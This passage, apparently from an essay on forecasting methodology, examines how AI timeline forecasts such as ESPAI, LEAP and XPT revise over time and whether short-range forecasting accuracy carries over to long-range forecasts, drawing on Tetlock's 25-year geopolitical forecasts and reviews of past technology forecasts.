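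A second test can identify forecasters whose revisions cancel out. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* shows that a coherent person's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. Movement is the squared change in the probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). In the first example, the forecast moves up or down by 0.2, so movement is 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and ends at either 0.24 or 0.16, so it falls by an average of 0.04, the same amount as the movement. A forecaster who swings between 20% and 60% year after year fails this test.

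Even people with money at stake seem to revise their beliefs by the wrong amount. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) examines betting and financial markets, where its theory implies that beliefs move too much long before the outcome and too little shortly before it. In the options data, traders' beliefs kept moving back and forth, but the traders became hardly more certain until a few weeks before a contract expired.

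Similar tests exist for forecasts that give a range of outcomes. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) turns such forecasts into probabilities that should vary by a known amount, and *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) tests calibration using only the revisions. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because someone who answers 40% every year, whatever happens, passes both of the simple tests above until the outcome is known.

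### How the survey dates have moved

Grace and colleagues report the following dates for a 50% chance from the three rounds of ESPAI.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Two revisions are too few to establish a steady drift, and these don't resemble one. The HLMI date moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years in just over a year. The FAOL date first moved 28 years further away, then 48 years closer.

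The 2022 curve put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, while the 2023 curve gives 50% by that year. A coherent forecaster could make that increase of about 17 percentage points after one surprising year.

A change in who answered probably doesn't explain the difference between the two surveys' forecasts. The 2023 survey drew on authors from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest. Grace and colleagues also compared the two years using only respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, to rule out question framing as the cause, and the change was highly significant (p = 0.0001). But the survey doesn't show how any one person's view changed.

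News is a better explanation for the jump in forecasts, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. The XPT results on language models show that the news surprised many forecasters. That makes the jump understandable, but we still can't tell whether the researchers were reasonable in 2022 or overlooked evidence they already had.

The researchers may also have overreacted in 2023. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If the researchers overreacted about HLMI, its expected date should tend to move later in subsequent surveys, whereas it should keep moving earlier if they underreacted.

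Older surveys don't show a steady trend either. At a conference in 2011, 35 people gave a median date of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom received answers from 170 of the 549 people they invited, and the median was 2040. Their definition was easier to meet than ESPAI's, since it required a machine to do only "most human professions" as well as a typical person. The median was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences but 2050 among the most cited AI researchers, so a different mix of respondents could move the date by years even if nobody changed their mind.

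Sarma and colleagues argue that the recent shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, markets and models. The shift may also mean that the dates in earlier forecasts were too late, since forecasters who expected their date to keep moving should have moved it at once. But these forecasters all follow the same news, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Some have also moved their dates both earlier and later, as the AI 2027 team did in 2025 and 2026.

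### The same panelists nine months apart

LEAP provides a cleaner test, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026. Panelists gave probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute calculated each person's expected level, the average of the levels weighted by that person's probabilities. Like a probability, an expected level should not drift predictably.

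| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times had all lived through the same nine months of news, so their answers are closer to one revision than to 264 independent ones. One upward revision is compatible with good calibration.

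The superforecasters' larger move closed about half of the gap between them and the experts. If they could have predicted in 2025 that they would later adopt the experts' view, they should have adopted it then. It would take several more rounds to find out whether such moves are predictable.

The large individual changes are more worrying than the averages. Of the 264 people, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. If a panelist's uncertainty has a standard deviation of one level, the variance is 1, and a coherent forecaster's squared revisions between now and 2040 should add up to 1 on average. A change of more than one level exceeds that total in nine months, with about 14 years still to go. Some panelists may have been much less certain than this, but others probably answered in a hurry or had forgotten their first answer.

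Whether the news justified the average rise depends on what panelists had expected. METR's record at 80% success went from 25 minutes in August 2025 to 1.5 hours in April 2026. If we ignore METR's change of tasks in January, the record doubled about every 138 days, almost exactly the pace of 2025. The news therefore gave panelists reason to revise mainly if they had expected progress to slow to the long-run average.

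A survey could ask panelists to predict the next AI results and to state in advance how each possible result would change their long-range forecasts. Researchers could then see whether panelists revised their forecasts because the results surprised them or because they had failed to account for something they already expected.

### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether XPT participants who were more accurate about the near future made different long-range forecasts from the others. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

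This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range. The institute could compare short-range accuracy only with beliefs about 2100, because nobody knows the outcomes yet. Suppose the right probability for some risk is 5%. Skilled forecasters might answer between 4% and 6%, and unskilled ones between 1% and 25%, with half of each group too low and half too high. Both groups would have the same median, and there might be no correlation between accuracy and the forecasts, even though the skill had carried over. But the forecasters who were more accurate at short range would agree with one another more closely, which researchers could check now.

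Thirty-eight questions may also be too few to identify the skilled forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions. A contestant whose forecasts were typically 10 percentage points from the true probabilities beat one who was typically 15 points away only about three times in four. By the same reasoning, the better contestant would win about two times in three over 38 questions.

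Picking out the best forecaster in a large group is harder still. When Aldous simulated 300 contestants with typical errors ranging from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often about the 100th most accurate. The best contestants gave nearly identical answers and so got nearly identical scores, while a few of the many weaker ones were lucky enough to beat them. The effect is much smaller if even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors are independent, which is unrealistic. In real tournaments, superforecasters have stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, so luck can't explain all of their success.

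A rough calculation shows what the XPT could have detected. Suppose that the true correlation between skill and a belief about risk is 0.3, and that skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores on 38 questions, with luck accounting for the rest. The correlation that researchers should expect to see is

0.3 × √0.3 = 0.16

With 169 participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would fail to detect this one almost half the time. With 152 questions of the same kind, skill would account for about 63% of the variation, the expected correlation would be 0.24, and the study would detect it nearly nine times in ten. The 30% is a guess, but if figures like these are right, the XPT result is good evidence against a strong link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about 2100, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

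Short-range and long-range forecasting may still require different skills. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that produced the first superforecasters, were made only one to six months ahead. A person can do well on such questions by following the news closely and adjusting quickly, but this helps little with forecasts for 2100. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call good short-range substitutes for long-run outcomes "elusive".

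Caviola and Saad tried a different substitute in their survey on digital minds, scoring experts on how well they predicted their peers' answers. Of about 50 correlations between these scores and the experts' own views, four were statistically significant, when two or three would be expected by chance. Experts who predicted their peers better tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, but Caviola and Saad warn that knowing colleagues' opinions may have little to do with being right.

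The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a better test of whether skill lasts as the forecast range grows. Researchers can then compare accuracy on forecasts made about eight years ahead with accuracy on the questions that resolved by 2025. That would be the first direct evidence on this from this group.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts in world politics

Outside AI, a few 25-year forecasts have already come due. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his research for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last outcomes became known in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). Both samples were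 small. The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, including 4 specialists in nuclear weapons, and the 1997 group had 34, including 11 specialists in nuclear weapons and 9 in border disputes.

The table gives the average Brier scores. The base-rate rule uses the frequency of change that later occurred as its forecast for every country, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and range | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base-rate rule | Rule of no change |
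|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but at 25 years they were still better than either rule. Specialists were clearly more accurate than other forecasters about nuclear weapons, but not about borders. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did become nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters.

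Accuracy depended at least as much on the subject as on how far ahead the forecast looked. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where change occurred than to one where it didn't. Specialists did so 97% of the time for nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, compared with 86% for borders five years ahead.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few facts may be enough to predict which countries will build a nuclear bomb, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that North Korea was five to ten years from a bomb, and it tested one nine years later. The specialists who made these forecasts relied on a theory, but they could observe the main causes it named.

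The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in this period. Because the study counts each country at several ranges and in both years, these three account for all ten cases of change among the 126 it analyses. Forecasters also spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with no options between 0% and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the results can't show how well people predict a technology that changes every few months.

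The study also included a check that nobody had to wait for. If the risk of an event is 10% in every five-year period, the risk over 25 years is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Most people who gave a probability of at least 10% for the first five years raised it too little for longer ranges. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate, so consistency between short and long ranges may be a useful sign of skill. The formula assumes a constant risk, so it would not suit high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), whose chance of arriving in a given year may rise quickly.

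A question about nuclear war produced a result much like the XPT's. In 1997 the specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists have the better score. But the two groups gave almost the same forecast for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so their accuracy so far doesn't help to choose between those forecasts. The specialists would also have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73, if such a war had broken out before 2007.

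Tetlock and colleagues extended the accuracy curves to 50 and 100 years. On nuclear weapons, both groups would still do better than someone who always answers 50%, but on borders they would stop doing better soon after 50 years. Always answering 50% is easy to beat, since it scores 0.25 (lower is better), while predicting no change scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons at 25 years. The curves are also based on forecasts at only three time horizons.

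Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and optimists about long-range forecasting state how large an advantage they expect specialists to have before the next study, to stop either side from explaining away unwelcome results. A sceptic might expect no advantage, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the usual scale of effect sizes, and an optimist might expect 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Ignoring measurement error, an advantage of 0.4, as in the nuclear forecasts, would be about 800 times as likely under the optimist's prediction as under the sceptic's. People who disagree about whether short-range skill carries over to AI could also state their predictions before the XPT's next questions resolve.

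### Old forecasts of technology

Technology forecasts are more relevant to AI than forecasts about borders, but old ones are harder to score. Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967 for the last third of the 20th century (*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*). A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communication were correct.

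Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. They also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and that those about computers and robots were more accurate than others. They could not explain this difference in accuracy from their data. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a longer report on the project found that quantitative trends predicted timing better than opinion did.

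These results favour measured trends over unaided judgement, but the comparison may be unfair. Forecasters can use a trend only where somebody has collected data, and the quantities people collect data on may be easier to predict. Long-range forecasts appeared to do worse than chance in the project's comparison with random guessing, but Muehlhauser does not find its model of a random guess convincing.

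Muehlhauser had hoped to use such records to judge how far Open Philanthropy could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He searched for past evaluations and commissioned a new one from the same researchers, but concluded that little could be learned from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a program that only passes IQ tests might satisfy a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A 1980 forecast of a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000 is precise enough to check, and was slightly too high.

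Even precise forecasts can be hard to check if nobody has kept the right statistics. Checking a prediction of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 required guesswork, because one source counted people from 15 and another gave a substantially different total. Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

Muehlhauser also criticises the design of the studies. Few included a simple baseline, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers. Without randomised experiments, researchers could not tell which methods had improved forecasts. The findings of even a sound study might not apply to other kinds of question.

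Recent AI surveys such as ESPAI and LEAP avoid several of these faults. But HLMI could be nearly as hard to judge as a "high-IQ machine", since it covers even tasks that no company has tried to automate.
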